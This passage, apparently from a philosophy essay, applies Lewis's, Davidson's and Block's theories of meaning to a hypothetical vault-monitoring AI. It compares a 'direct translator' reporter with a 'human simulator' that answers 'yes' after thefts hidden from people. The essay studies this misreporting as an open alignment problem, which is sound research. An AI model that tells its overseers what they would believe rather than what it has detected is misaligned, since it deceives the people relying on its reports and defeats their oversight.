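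Stalnaker considers one way to apply the remedy to thought, which is to allow a set of possible worlds to be the content of someone's beliefs only if some theory about natural properties would pick out that set. He doubts that this would help, and the example suggests why. "The diamond is safe" and "the diamond is gone" are about equally natural, so a ban on unnatural contents excludes neither interpretation. Charity may exclude the second, which attributes a strange desire and a belief that the evidence doesn't support, but that reason doesn't depend on naturalness. Williams (2005) defends the appeal to natural properties against the charge that it is ad hoc, but also argues that it has "severe limitations".

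### How much naturalness should count

If we set these doubts aside and let naturalness count, we need to know how much it counts. Let c be the number of points an interpreter deducts for choosing the answer reading, where each correct answer is worth one point. Over all 1,100 cases, the simulator scores 1,080 on the world reading and 1,100 − c on the answer reading, so the world reading is better if c is more than 20. The translator scores 1,100 on the world reading and 1,080 − c on the answer reading, so the world reading is better whatever the value of c.

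If the penalty c is less than 20, the two reporters differ in content and both are always right. If c is more than 20, they mean the same thing and the simulator is wrong about the 20 hidden thefts. A large enough penalty therefore restores the complaint that Christiano and colleagues started from.

However, the number 20 depends on how many cases the engineer chose to test. If she had tested 10,000 new cases with the same proportion of thefts, the charge would have had to exceed 2,000. It makes more sense to state the threshold as a share of the cases that count.

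| Cases that count | Hidden thefts | Charge needed for the world reading |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 training cases | 0 | Anything above zero |
| Training cases and 100 new ones | 20 | More than 1.8 percent |
| Training cases and 10,000 new ones | 2,000 | More than 18.2 percent |
| The 100 new cases only | 20 | More than 20 percent |

The meaning of the simulator's answers can't depend on which test the engineer ran. If dispositions belong in the base, all possible inputs should count, but there is no obvious way to weight them. If we weighted each input by how often it comes up in practice, the meaning of "yes" would depend on the number of burglars in the neighborhood. We could instead weight all possible videos equally, since a digital camera can record only finitely many videos of a given length. But nearly all of them are random static, and we learn little about diamonds from what a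 human would say about static.

Lewis says that the trade-off between fit and naturalness is vague, and he accepts that this leaves some indeterminacy. He grants that a brief stage in the life of a rabbit may be almost as good a candidate for the meaning of "rabbit" as the rabbit itself. If the reasonable values of c lie on both sides of the threshold, there may be no fact about what the simulator means. The translator's meaning would still be settled, because zero or any positive value of c gives it the world reading.

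A fixed charge has another odd result. Suppose c is 20.5. If the cases that count include 20 hidden thefts, all of the simulator's answers are about the diamond, but if they include 21, all of its answers are about what people would say, even those about an empty pedestal in plain view. Stalnaker makes a general objection of this kind to Lewis. If a person's whole theory of the world fixes what each of her words means, then a small change in the theory changes the meaning of almost everything she says, which makes it hard to explain how people communicate or change their minds.

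We might hope to set the charge from clear cases. Suppose a polling firm trains a model to answer questions such as "Is crime rising?" as voters would, and voters are wrong about 35 of 100 such questions. The model's answers are surely about what voters think. If the charge were more than 35 percent, we would have to interpret them as claims about crime that are often wrong. A charge of 10 percent would give the right result for the polling model and, if we count all 1,100 cases, would give the world reading for the simulator.

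But no single charge explains all the clear cases. The thermometer that runs two degrees high would always be right if "20" meant 18 degrees. Being at 18 degrees is just as natural as being at 20, so naturalness can't be why we reject that reading. We reject it because of the scale the maker intended. Purpose also explains why the polling model's answers are about voters. If purpose is what matters, both reporters get the world reading, since the engineers wanted to know about the diamond. This seems a better argument for the world reading than any particular value of c. But because it relies on what the engineers wanted, it may establish only what the reporter is supposed to mean, not what it does mean.

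### What is natural to a network

So far, the answer reading has counted as unnatural because its definition in terms of physics is long. But a neural network doesn't compute with such definitions, and it might be able to compute what a human would say more easily than where the diamond is.

If the videos often show guards and thieves, the predictor may already have to model what people notice and believe, leaving the human simulator much less to compute. The translator's task could be easy if the predictor tracks the diamond as a single object, and very hard if it represents the room without using objects at all. Which property is easier to compute therefore depends on how the predictor works, which the description of the vault doesn't specify.

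*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* bears on whether ease of computation should affect meaning. It distinguishes properties that are natural for the purposes of meaning from those that are natural for the purposes of learning. A property is natural for learning if it is reasonable to extend it from observed cases to new ones without first having evidence that this works. Part of Lewis's theory is correct only if these are the same properties, which is not obvious.

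If we judged naturalness by each network's own habits of learning, each would get the reading on which it is never wrong, as it does under the rule that maximizes truth. The simulator learned to extend the pattern of human answers to new cases, and the translator learned to extend the pattern of diamonds, so human answers would be more natural for the simulator and diamonds for the translator. Lewis avoids this result because his natural properties are the same for everyone, but he then has to explain why a system that works with other properties should mean ours.

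Training can run into a version of Putnam's problem. We can think of a reporter as applying a dictionary that links English words to the predictor's internal variables, and of the labelers' answers as a theory that the dictionary has to make true. Any dictionary that makes the answers true has a low training loss. The loss is the same whether "diamond" is linked to the predictor's variable for the diamond or to its variable for a diamond-shaped patch on the screen, as long as the two variables agree in the training cases. If the labelers make mistakes, a scrambled dictionary that makes their wrong answers true has a lower loss than the correct one.

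It is therefore not enough to guarantee that the reporter will faithfully report whatever its dictionary yields. In an extreme case, the reporter might predict what the labeler will say and then make up a dictionary on which that answer is true. This is possible in principle, because logicians have general methods for constructing an interpretation of any consistent set of sentences. The reporter would then have the form of a translator but give the same answers as the human simulator.

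Engineers could ask more questions, which would eliminate dictionaries that work by coincidence. They could also penalize complicated dictionaries, which would roughly build Lewis's constraint into training. But a dictionary that follows human judgment will pass every test that humans label, and a penalty for complexity helps only if the correct dictionary is simpler than its rivals.

### Distant causes and the triangle

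Stalnaker would replace the appeal to naturalness with constraints on how a subject's beliefs as a whole are caused. Lewis also gives causes some role, although he is skeptical of causal theories of reference. He says that if round things in front of the eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. The word "typically" allows for error, since other things may sometimes cause the same state.

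But the state has causes at several distances. A round plate reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the retina sends signals along a nerve. Quine thought a theory of meaning should start near the end of this chain. In his best-known example, a translator hears someone say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Quine matched this sentence with the patterns of sensory stimulation that would lead the speaker to assent to it, rather than with the rabbit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he did this because, according to science itself, we get information about the world only through impacts on our sensory receptors.

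Quine matches sentences when the same stimulations prompt assent to them. By that standard, the simulator's "yes" in the vault case is a good translation of the labeler's, since both depend on how the video looks, while the translator's "yes" seems to mean something different.

Davidson thought that his teacher, Quine, was wrong to tie meaning to the stimulation of nerve endings rather than to the objects that cause it. An interpreter matches a speaker's words with things they can both see, such as rabbits, and usually knows nothing about the speaker's nerve endings. Davidson imagined a speaker whose senses are wired so that a passing warthog stimulates them as a rabbit would stimulate ours. It is much more sensible to say that the word he uses for warthogs means "warthog" than to translate it as "rabbit" and say that he is wrong every time he uses it of a warthog. If stimulation fixed meaning,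 a speaker could be wrong about nearly everything around him. Matching words with the objects that cause the stimulation ties what he means to the things he is dealing with. On Davidson's view, the labeler's sentence is about the diamond because diamonds typically prompt it, and she is mistaken when a doctored video prompts it instead.

Davidson later used the idea of triangulation to answer the remaining question of how distant the relevant cause should be. Two people respond to something in the world, such as a rabbit, and also to each other's responses. If we trace the causes of each person's response outward, the lines meet at the rabbit. The stimulation of one person's eyes is not the relevant cause, because it does not cause what the other person says.

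We can try to draw the same triangle with the diamond, the labeler and the reporter at its corners. In the training cases, the labeler, the translator and the simulator all say "yes" when the diamond is on the pedestal. The two reporters learned from the same labels, so the history of their answers includes the same diamonds. If that history determines what their answers mean, both reporters are talking about the diamond, and the simulator is wrong about hidden thefts in the same way as the labeler.

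However, the triangle is weaker here than it is between two people. The reporter is asked where the diamond will be after the plan, and it answers before anyone carries out the plan, so the diamond's final position can't cause the answer. At best, the answer and the final position have common causes, such as where the diamond started and what the plan does to it. The diamonds in past training cases did help cause the reporter's way of answering, but only through videos and labels.

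Those videos and labels are a more serious problem because they are shared causes too. Triangulation rules out the stimulation of a person's eyes because it is private, but a video file isn't. The labeler watches the whole recording and the predictor receives its first part, so the causal chains leading back from them meet at the camera, well before they reach the diamond. The label is even closer to the reporter, since training compares the reporter's answers with labels and never with diamonds.

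Putnam mentions a similar difficulty for the theory that a word refers to the dominant source of the beliefs we express with it. The dominant source of most people's beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks, but those beliefs are about electrons. The philosopher Gareth Evans, who proposed the theory, responded by restricting the kinds of causal chain that count. We would need a similar restriction to conclude that the reporter's reports are about the diamond rather than the labels, and a restriction that ruled out the labels might still imply that the reports are about the video.

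We have good reason to interpret the labeler's word "diamond" as referring to diamonds themselves, not their images on camera. She has seen diamonds in shop windows and rings, may have handled one, and can use the word without any camera being involved. Many different causal chains lead to her use of "diamond", and diamonds are the common element. A reporter trained only on the vault has a single kind of chain, which includes both the diamond and its image. Adding sensors that work in different ways, such as a scale under the pedestal, would give the reporter more chains that share the diamond. Unfortunately, they would also share what a human would conclude from all the sensors.

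Triangulation also requires each party to respond to the other, and in the vault almost all the correction goes one way. If a child says that the cat has gone and her father disagrees, he can look under the sofa and change his mind. When a translator outputs "no" and the label is "yes", training pushes the translator toward "yes", even if the diamond has gone. The engineers could change this by opening the vault when a reporter's answer differs from the label, and correcting the label if they find the pedestal empty. The diamond would then affect the reporter's training by a route other than the camera. A human simulator trained on the corrected labels would learn to predict what people would say after looking inside, and the two readings of its "yes" would differ only over thefts that an inspection would miss.

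## Reporters that give the same answer to every possible input

A human simulator answers from what its labelers know, so better labels bring its answers closer to the direct translator's. If we keep improving the simulated human's knowledge until she has all the predictor's information, the two reporters never disagree. So far, an interpreter could distinguish them mainly by their answers about hidden thefts. Without that difference, an interpretationist seems forced to say that their answers mean the same thing.

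### A simulator of a fully informed human

The formulas for the Game of Life show how the two reporters could agree. In the ordinary simulator's formula, the human sees only the counts obs(w) for each cell history w. Suppose she sees all of w instead and can recognize objects in a pattern of cells. She then gives probability 1 to an object being at a given place and time if w has the object's pattern there, and 0 otherwise. The simulator's sum reduces to the sum of p(w) over the histories that have the pattern there, which is the translator's formula.

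The predictor can't identify the actual history. But a human who learns only the probabilities p(w) can do the same addition and get the same number.

This informed simulator is a natural limit of Christiano and colleagues' family of human simulators, though they did not describe it. The simulated human must be an idealized one who understands everything she learns, believes it, reasons about it without mistakes and answers frankly. If she fails to understand some fact about transistors, the two reporters will give different answers about some plan, which is the easier case.

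The informed simulator differs from the translator because its answer comes from a step that represents what a person would say, and the translator has no such step. To tell a person where the diamond is, both reporters need the predictor's variables converted into terms that she understands. A simulator that did this first, and then worked out what she would say, would contain a translator. But it could instead model her studying the raw variables for as long as she needed, so that the conversion happened only within the model of her reasoning. The two reporters are like two people who add the numbers from 1 to 100, one by adding each in turn and the other by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result.

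### The argument for shared content

Interpretationism then seems to support a short argument:

1. The best interpretation of a system's behavior, including what it would do in other circumstances, fixes what its answers mean.
2. The translator and the informed simulator behave alike in all circumstances.
3. Their answers therefore mean the same.

This argument still holds when interpretations tie, because systems with the same base also have the same ties. Byrne argues that if it is indeterminate whether two physical duplicates in identical surroundings believe something, an interpreter should say it is indeterminate for both, rather than credit one with the belief and deny it to the other. Similarly, if there is no fact about whether the translator's "yes" has the world reading, there is no fact about whether the simulator's "yes" does.

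The reporters give the same answers, but the simulator probably takes longer, and we treat hesitation in people as evidence of what they think. An engineer could remove this difference by making the translator wait. The reporters may also respond differently to activations that no video and plan would produce, but those differences don't count. Treating the predictor and reporter as one system doesn't reveal a difference in behavior either, because the predictor makes the same forecasts whichever reporter the engineers attach to it.

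Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the answers are about the diamond. Suppose the predictor misses five thefts in the engineer's 1,100 cases. Both reporters say "yes" in those five, so if "yes" means that the diamond is there, each is right 1,095 times. If "yes" instead means that a fully informed human would say the diamond is there, each is right all 1,100 times, because that human knows only what the predictor knows and would miss the same thefts. A rule that maximizes true answers would therefore imply that even the translator is talking about an imaginary person. A penalty for unnatural meanings would correct this if it outweighed five true answers, or about 0.5 percent of the total. The two reporters would still get the same reading, whatever the size of the penalty.

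### Machines that behave like people

The claim that behavior fixes content is more controversial. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends an opposing view he calls psychologism: two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and possible behavior, yet only one of them be intelligent, because they process information differently. By "intelligent" he means roughly having thought or reason, rather than being clever.

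Block's main example is a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. As Cameron explains in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* (2013), a large team of programmers writes out and stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and gives the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that match everything said so far. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He extends the example to a robot whose programmers have also listed a sensible action for every series of sensory inputs.

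Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* retells the story with spreadsheets. A computer replaces someone's brain and exchanges radio signals with the body. Each row of a sheet pairs a possible state of the senses with a command to the muscles and the number of the next sheet to open. A reporter could similarly use a table that lists the translator's answer beside every possible video, plan and question.

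Peacocke's brainless body, which a computer on Mars controls, is meant to show something similar. According to Cameron, Peacocke objects that no states of the body and computer are related to one another as common sense takes beliefs, experiences, memories and intentions to be related. His objection is not to the distance or the Martians. Byrne also considers the Martians a distraction, since shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull should not change our opinion. If it mattered whether thinking beings controlled the body, an interpreter would first have to find out whether the Martians think, and Venusians might be controlling them.

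Block also briefly describes a machine much more like the human simulator. It controls a robot by working out what a particular person would do from a description of her body, brain or psychology. He says it is "hardly obvious" that manipulating descriptions of her thinking is itself thinking.

These examples are about whether a system thinks at all, while the question about the reporters is whether their answers differ in content. The examples are still a problem for the argument, because if behavior doesn't settle whether a system means anything, it can hardly settle what the system means.

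However, Block does not think that every inner difference matters. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds are designed differently. One species might reason directly with English sentences, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logical form explicit. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent. Someone who uses his machine against the argument therefore has to show that the translator and the simulator differ as a person differs from a lookup table, not merely as humans differ from these Martians. Since both reporters draw inferences from the predictor's state and neither looks up its answers, their difference seems closer to the one between humans and Martians.

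### Three replies to Block and Peacocke

Some interpretationists might reply that such machines are impossible at any realistic size. A black-and-white picture of only 900 dots can take about 10^271 different forms, so a table with a row for each would need far more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe (usually estimated at about 10^80). Block answers that a claim about what thinking is must hold in every logically possible case, including those that physics rules out. Cameron agrees, because interpretationists separate the concept of thought from any view about how thinking works physically, and it would be arbitrary to make an exception here. The reply also does not help interpretationists with the reporters, because the informed simulator computes its answers without a table, so its size is not an obvious obstacle.

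A bolder response is to accept that the machines think. Cameron reports that Dennett does this by comparing Block's machine to an Oscar Wilde who lies awake preparing retorts and delivers them later. We would still call Wilde intelligent, so perhaps the machine merely does its thinking at an unusual time. Cameron finds the comparison unconvincing because Wilde prepared his own retorts, whereas programmers wrote the machine's lines. The programmers also never had most of the thoughts those lines express, such as that this sunrise is beautiful, because they were not there to see it.

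Cameron prefers the philosopher William Child's diagnosis, which is that when we hear about the machine, we may imagine someone consciously looking up answers he doesn't understand. But the look-up is part of the mechanism that produces the machine's behavior. The machine as a whole doesn't consult its table, any more than a person consults her neurons, and we have no more reason to expect it to be aware of the look-up than to expect people to be aware of what their brains are doing. Cameron adds that people have a poor record of judging unfamiliar minds, and that their intuitions might change if they lived and joked with such a machine for years.

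Cameron says that information stored in a machine can have one meaning for its programmers without having the same meaning for the machine. She does not discuss reporters, but her point applies to them. An engineer might label one stage of the informed simulator "what a person would say" because the numbers there encode a prediction about a person, but it does not follow that the simulator's answer is about a person. The label describes how the simulator reaches its answer, so an interpretationist who looks only at behavior has no reason to use it to decide what the answer means.

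But this response is incomplete, because Peacocke's objection was about how the machine's states cause one another and its behavior, and Cameron deliberately sets aside the causal role of mental states. She shows that the look-up process need not rule out genuine beliefs at a higher level, but she doesn't show that the machine has such beliefs.

The remaining option is to widen the base beyond present behavior, perhaps to include the machine's history. According to Cameron, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami compares Block's machine to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane with lines that Cyrano whispers to him. An interpreter who learned where the lines came from would no longer credit Christian with poetic talent, and Ben-Yami thinks that learning the machine's history would show that it lacks intelligence. Cameron replies that nobody whispers to the machine during a conversation,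 and that once built, it has a stable ability to respond sensibly, however much it owes to its programmers. Whoever is right about Block's machine, this kind of history doesn't distinguish the reporters, because both learned from the same labelers.

Byrne's reply to Peacocke widens the base to include whatever inner facts matter. If those facts include the steps by which a reporter reaches its answers, the first premise of the argument for shared content is false, because the two reporters no longer have the same base. This leaves open whether an interpretationist can say which inner facts matter and why.

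### Lewis's two Karls

Someone might try to defend the argument by appealing to Lewis's presupposition that two physically identical Karls cannot differ in what they think or mean. Lewis calls this "a sort of minimal materialism". It is minimal partly because his physical base, P, would include the physics of astral bodies if there were any. The presupposition also allows that the physical facts might determine what Karl thinks even if nobody could state his thoughts in the language of physics.

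Lewis's presupposition doesn't apply to two Karls who are alike only in behavior. If one Karl calculates 7 times 8 and another remembers the answer, they differ in P even if they always say "56" at the same moment. The translator and the informed simulator also differ in P, because different things happen inside them between the question and the answer. The presupposition therefore doesn't imply that they share content.

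It doesn't imply that they differ, either. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, compares minds to a picture made of a million dots, each light or dark. The picture can't change unless some dot does, but not every change in the dots affects the picture's overall pattern. The difference between the reporters' computations might be like a change in the dots that leaves the pattern the same.

Whether the two reporters differ in content depends on which physical differences affect the interpretation. Lewis's original constraints use Karl's evidence and training, his bodily movements and what he is disposed to say. They don't use the inner steps that lead from his evidence to his movements. So if the two reporters have the same evidence and training, these constraints seem to assign them the same interpretation. The base includes the reporters' inner workings, but a fact in the base affects the interpretation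 only if some constraint uses it.

A constraint based on how beliefs arise might use more of the base. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, proposes that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which it is best disposed to know things. Suppose we could interpret a traveler as believing either what he reads in the station's timetable or what he overhears from the staff. Other things being equal, we should choose the timetable, because relying on it is a better way to know when trains leave, even if it is sometimes wrong. We might compare the translator to a traveler who reads the timetable and the simulator to one who asks a person, except that the informed human never misreads what she learns. Asking her is as reliable as checking the predictor directly, so Siantonas's proposal gives no obvious reason to interpret the two reporters differently.

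Lewis's later account leaves more room for a difference in content. *Reduction of Mind* identifies a mental state as whatever typically plays the causal role that common sense gives it, including its effects on other mental states. Since a state need only play its role typically, Lewis can allow for a "resolute deceiver", who is disposed to behave, whatever happens, as if his mental states were different. A sincere person could match this deceiver in all behavior and still believe something different, so Lewis could not accept that behavior alone fixes content. Pelczar describes interpretationist theories as no less liberal than behaviorism about what can have mental representations, which may be true of Dennett's theory but does not fit Lewis's.

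It is harder to say what would make the simulator a resolute deceiver. We can attribute a hidden belief to a human deceiver because he is in a state that usually plays the role of that belief in people. A newly designed reporter doesn't belong to an established kind, so we can't look at other members of its kind to learn what its states usually do.

### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett also holds that a system's dispositions are not enough to fix content, because he interprets behavior in its circumstances. One of his examples is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine in a state that lets the customer have a drink. In the United States, this state means roughly that a quarter has arrived. If a metal slug triggers it, the machine has made an error.

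Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama and installs it to accept quarter-balboas, coins it cannot distinguish from quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and it would respond to any coin just as before. Yet its state now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and the machine would be mistaken if an American quarter triggered that state. According to Dennett, what the state means depends on the function people have given the machine, and there is no deeper fact about its meaning.

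Two machines can therefore have all the same dispositions and still differ in content. To allow for this, the argument about the reporters must start from the claim that behavior, surroundings and use together determine content.

The argument still holds after this change. Both reporters work in the same vault and answer the same people, who rely on their answers in the same way. Training rewarded both for matching the same labels. If these facts and the reporters' behavior determine what their answers mean, then their answers mean the same thing. The coin machine is more relevant to the simulator sold for predicting juries, whose answers might differ in content from those of its exact copy in the vault.

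The makers' purposes could also differ, if one team of engineers set out to build a translator and another used the same labels to model an informed human. On Dennett's account, this could be a reason to interpret the two reporters differently. But the same training procedure might produce either reporter, depending on the random numbers it started from. The engineers would then have had only one purpose, so the coin machine example would give no way to distinguish the two reporters.

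### Differences that never show

If the reporters have the same behavior, surroundings and use, they can differ only in how they compute their answers. Block describes how defenders of functionalism often respond to such differences. Suppose you discovered that a team of tiny agents inside your best friend's head produced everything he did by imitating the workings of a mind. These philosophers say you shouldn't conclude that he lacks intelligence, because inner events that make no difference to actual or possible behavior are irrelevant. Pelczar takes a similar view of cognition. If a robot's artificial brain turned every input into the same output as yours does, he thinks the robot would believe that voles are mammals if you do, whatever happened in between.

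An opponent can reply that changing the reporters would reveal the difference between them. If damage cut off the part of the informed simulator that gives the imaginary human the predictor's knowledge, the simulator might answer as an ordinary observer would and say "yes" after a hidden theft. The same damage could not affect the translator, because it has no such part.

Retraining can also reveal differences between systems that have always behaved alike. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 4 gives the same outputs as one that multiplies its input by 2 twice. If we train both on a single example with input 1 and correct output 3, each network's output is initially too high by 1. A simple training rule lowers each weight by 0.1 times this error times that weight's effect on the output. The first network's single weight falls from 4 to 3.9. In the second network, both weights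 fall from 2 to 1.8, so it now multiplies its input by 3.24.

This is a real difference, but nobody would conclude that the networks' outputs had meant different things all along. Retraining can expose even trivial differences in mechanism, so the fact that it would expose one between the reporters does not show that they differ in content.

The damaged simulator is a more serious example, because its failure reflects its reliance on human judgment. But this may show only where it gets its information. Suppose two clerks report how many boxes are in a warehouse. One counts them, while the other phones a colleague who counts them. If the phone line fails, only the second clerk will start guessing. Yet the second clerk, like the first, was making claims about the boxes, not about what his colleague would say.

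It is also doubtful whether facts about a damaged or retrained system belong in the base. Block distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system would do given certain inputs, from a capacity, which is what it would do given certain inputs and certain internal states. A paralyzed person may have the capacity to answer a question without being disposed to answer it. If an interpretation has to fit capacities, then the base does include facts about what a system would do after some internal changes.

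Cameron tries to say which changes count by imagining a cosmologist who is completely paralyzed and whose doctors mistakenly believe she is in a coma. We could learn her thoughts by giving her an implant that moves a cursor on a screen. Cameron suggests that this is a fair test because it restores her ability to express herself without changing her capacity to think. Improving her memory would not be a fair test, since she might then have thoughts she couldn't have had before. By this standard, retraining a reporter or damaging the simulator's source of information seems more like improving her memory, because either change affects how the reporter arrives at answers. The altered reporter's answers are then better evidence about the altered reporter than about what the original meant.

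The opponent has a stronger case if the reporters keep learning while they work. Their responses to correction would then be part of their normal behavior, and two reporters that agree today might disagree tomorrow after the same correction. That would make the second premise false, because the reporters would not behave alike in all circumstances. The argument applies most clearly to networks with frozen weights, which can't learn in this way.

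An engineer may have good reason to look for the difference even if it isn't a difference in meaning. If she plans to update the reporter, she needs to know whether the new version will still answer "no" when a thief has taken the diamond, and she can't learn that from the current version's answers.

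## Whether facts about internal mechanism can enter the interpretation

An engineer who looks inside a reporter may learn how it reaches its answers. An interpretationist could add this information to the data that an interpretation has to fit. She could also use it to support new principles that constrain interpretation, which would change what makes an interpretation good.

Horse racing illustrates the difference between new data and a new principle. A photo-finish camera gives the officials new data about which horse crossed the line first. That data can change which horse they declare the winner, but it doesn't change what counts as winning. A rule that awarded the race to the most graceful horse would be a new principle, because it would change what counts as winning.

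### Data and principles

Lewis's P is the whole physical truth about Karl, so his base includes anything the engineer might find. Lewis even includes the fact that Karl has some states, whatever their nature, that form a certain pattern of causes and effects, which is the sort of fact a reporter's wiring diagram describes.

But data affect the interpretation only if some principle uses them. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott argues that Lewis's early principles leave some data unused. Lewis first stated charity in terms of the evidence Karl has actually received, and rationalization in terms of what Karl actually does. Suppose Karl is afraid of clowns and would run if he saw a red nose, but he never sees one. P includes this disposition, but neither principle uses it. Lewis's later statements of the principles do cover what Karl would do if he received different evidence.

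Facts about circuits also need a principle connecting them to content, and Lewis holds that this principle can't come from "esoteric scientific findings". Suppose neuroscientists discovered that every human belief comes with a certain rhythm in the brain, and someone concluded that a reporter without the rhythm believes nothing. Lewis could accept the discovery about human brains but reject the conclusion, because the rhythm isn't part of what people mean by "belief".

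The ban is less strict than it sounds. Lewis allows decision theory, which few people have studied, because he thinks it only organizes what everyone already accepts about choice. Elliott quotes a 1973 letter in which Lewis says that a principle is common sense if an ordinary person can recognize it, once someone has stated and explained it, as something she believed all along. Speakers know the grammar of their language in much the same way. A principle that passes this test could apply to very technical data.

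### The calculator with a defect

In *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) gives inner states a more direct role. In a postscript to his essay on Karl, he calls his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic" because it tried to interpret Karl without considering others like him.

Lewis's example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of its hardware states counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of that state's causes and effects in calculators of this model. Suppose one 58C has a manufacturing defect, so that it can still get into this state, but the state has different causes and effects. Someone who examined only this calculator would have no reason to connect the state with 6099241494. Lewis thinks we would still be right to say that the defective calculator, when in this state, has the number in register 17, because that is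 what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally.

Lewis treats people in the same way. An interpreter needs a scheme, a rule that assigns beliefs, desires and meanings to someone's total physical state at a moment. The scheme covers every member of a kind at every time, and also some members as they might have been. The best scheme is the one that best fits the constraints across all these cases. Karl has whatever attitudes that scheme assigns to his state. He might therefore believe he is a fool, even if the interpretation that best fits Karl alone leaves that belief out.

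On Lewis's scheme, two systems can behave alike and differ in content. Suppose an engineer installs copies of a direct translator in 1,000 vaults, and a fault in the last step of one copy makes it answer "yes" whenever the video would convince a human. After a hidden theft, the faulty copy enters the same internal state as the other 999 would, so on this scheme it has still registered the theft, even though it gives the human simulator's answer. A real human simulator could give all the same answers without ever being in such a state.

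Lewis admits that the view has a drawback, because whether Karl is in pain, or thinks himself a fool, seems to depend on Karl and not on what causes what in other people. As a compromise, he allows that a mental state may fail to play its usual role in an exceptional individual. Such exceptions must be rare, since a state's usual role is the one it plays in most cases.

### What a reporter's kind might be

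We can identify what kind of thing a 58C is by its model number, but trained networks have no such convenient label, and the kind we choose for them affects the result. Lewis did not discuss trained networks, so these applications are inferences.

| Kind | Members | Result for a human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Copies of one network, run on any input | Every member is a simulator, so none is a defective translator |
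| Same training procedure | Every network it could produce from different random starting weights | Depends on which type of reporter is more common |
| Users of English | People, and machines that answer questions in English | An exception among speakers who mean that the diamond is there |

Grouping networks by their weights makes their states easy to compare, because each unit has the same function in every copy. But a kind defined this way only helps us interpret copies that have gone wrong. Lewis foresaw something similar for people. If human brains turned out to differ enormously, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and possible versions of him, and the correction in the postscript would make little difference.

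Grouping networks by their training procedure has stranger results. If 95 of 100 training runs produced translators, we might call the other five networks defective translators and take their "yes" to be about the diamond. But if 95 runs produced simulators and the answer reading fitted those best, the five translators would be the exceptions. A translator that said "no" after a hidden theft would then be making a false claim about what people would say. It is hard to believe that the meaning of one network's answers depends on how other training runs turned out. The faulty calculator also departs from its maker's design, whereas a simulator may be just what the training procedure rewards.

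Comparing states across training runs is also difficult. An engineer can swap two units in a layer, along with all their connections, and the network will compute exactly what it did before. Unit 12 in one network may therefore play the same role as unit 40 in another. Lewis discusses a simple version of this problem, in which two calculators of the same design store the carried number in different registers because a switch selects register A in one and register B in the other. He says we should look for a common description, which here is that both machines use a state of the register that the switch selects. For networks, the common description might be "the units whose activity follows the diamond", which is less obviously neutral about content than a description of a switch.

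If it is unclear which kind matters, and the choice affects what Karl thinks, Lewis accepts that Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. He suggests that we can credit Karl with only the attitudes that all the competing schemes assign or, "more daringly", with every attitude that any of them assigns. Under the first option, we can say little about the simulator's answer after a hidden theft, whereas under the second, its "yes" is both a false claim about the diamond and a true one about people.

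Lewis's requirement that exceptions be rare also has critics. His madman has mental states with thoroughly abnormal causes and effects. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels argue that we can conceive of whole communities of such people, whose beliefs fail even a minimal standard of rationality. A production line of human simulators would resemble one of these communities. If every vault's predictor registers hidden thefts and every reporter says that all is well, there is no normal majority in which the registered theft leads to the answer "no". Lewis could reply that the forecasts still depend on the theft in every vault. Smithies and colleagues conclude that our concept of belief also has a first-person side, because we experience our beliefs as feelings of conviction. That doesn't help an interpreter with a reporter unless she already knows whether it feels anything.

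### How far Lewis goes beyond behavior

According to Elliott, many philosophers wrongly think that Lewis reduced Karl's attitudes to patterns of behavior in response to evidence. Lewis later called the essay on Karl "too behaviouristic", explaining that it began as a conversation with Davidson in which he conceded too much for the sake of common ground. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis says that a behaviorist interprets the subject, whereas he would interpret the subject's inner state by looking for the beliefs and desires that make best sense of the behavior this state typically causes.

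Elliott explains the role of content in this theory by comparing it with temperature. We assign numbers to temperatures so that hotter things get higher numbers, but a temperature does not represent its number. Similarly, we assign contents to inner states to keep track of how those states affect one another and the body.

Elliott reconstructs one of the rules for assigning probabilities and utilities to a subject's states from a simplified model of Lewis's. Suppose an interpreter assigns probabilities P and utilities U to a state S. For any evidence e that would move the subject from S to another state, S', the interpreter must assign to S' the same utilities and the probabilities P(· | e), which are P updated on e. The subject in S' must also do whatever has the highest expected utility given those assignments.

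For example, an interpreter might read a state of the vault as 20 percent confidence that the diamond is gone. Suppose that on this reading the vault expects the scale under the pedestal to read light with probability 0.9 if the diamond is gone, and 0.1 if it is there. A light reading should raise its confidence to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 percent.

The light reading must therefore produce a state that the interpreter can interpret as 69 percent confidence. That state must also lead to what is sensible at that confidence, given the vault's desires, which might be locking the doors. If, under the rest of her scheme, the new state counts as 5 percent confidence, that is evidence against her interpretation of the old one.

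Under this rule, inner states matter, but only through their causes and effects. Like Lewis's original constraints, the rule leaves out the steps in between, so it may not distinguish two reporters that never disagree.

### Starting from the computation

Chalmers describes a project he calls computational interpretation. For a neural network, the task is to work out the system's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings. He contrasts this with Davidson's project, which starts from behavior, and Lewis's, which starts from all the physical facts. A computational interpreter can ignore what the chips are made of unless it affects the computation.

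Chalmers hopes that such work will lead to "thought logging", a running record of what an AI system believes and wants. His example is a chess program whose log records the goal of winning, 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Better logs would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it. A log of the SmartVault might record that a theft is likely, that the camera will show a diamond anyway, and that the reporter will say "yes". The log would still need another entry for what "yes" means, because these three don't specify it.

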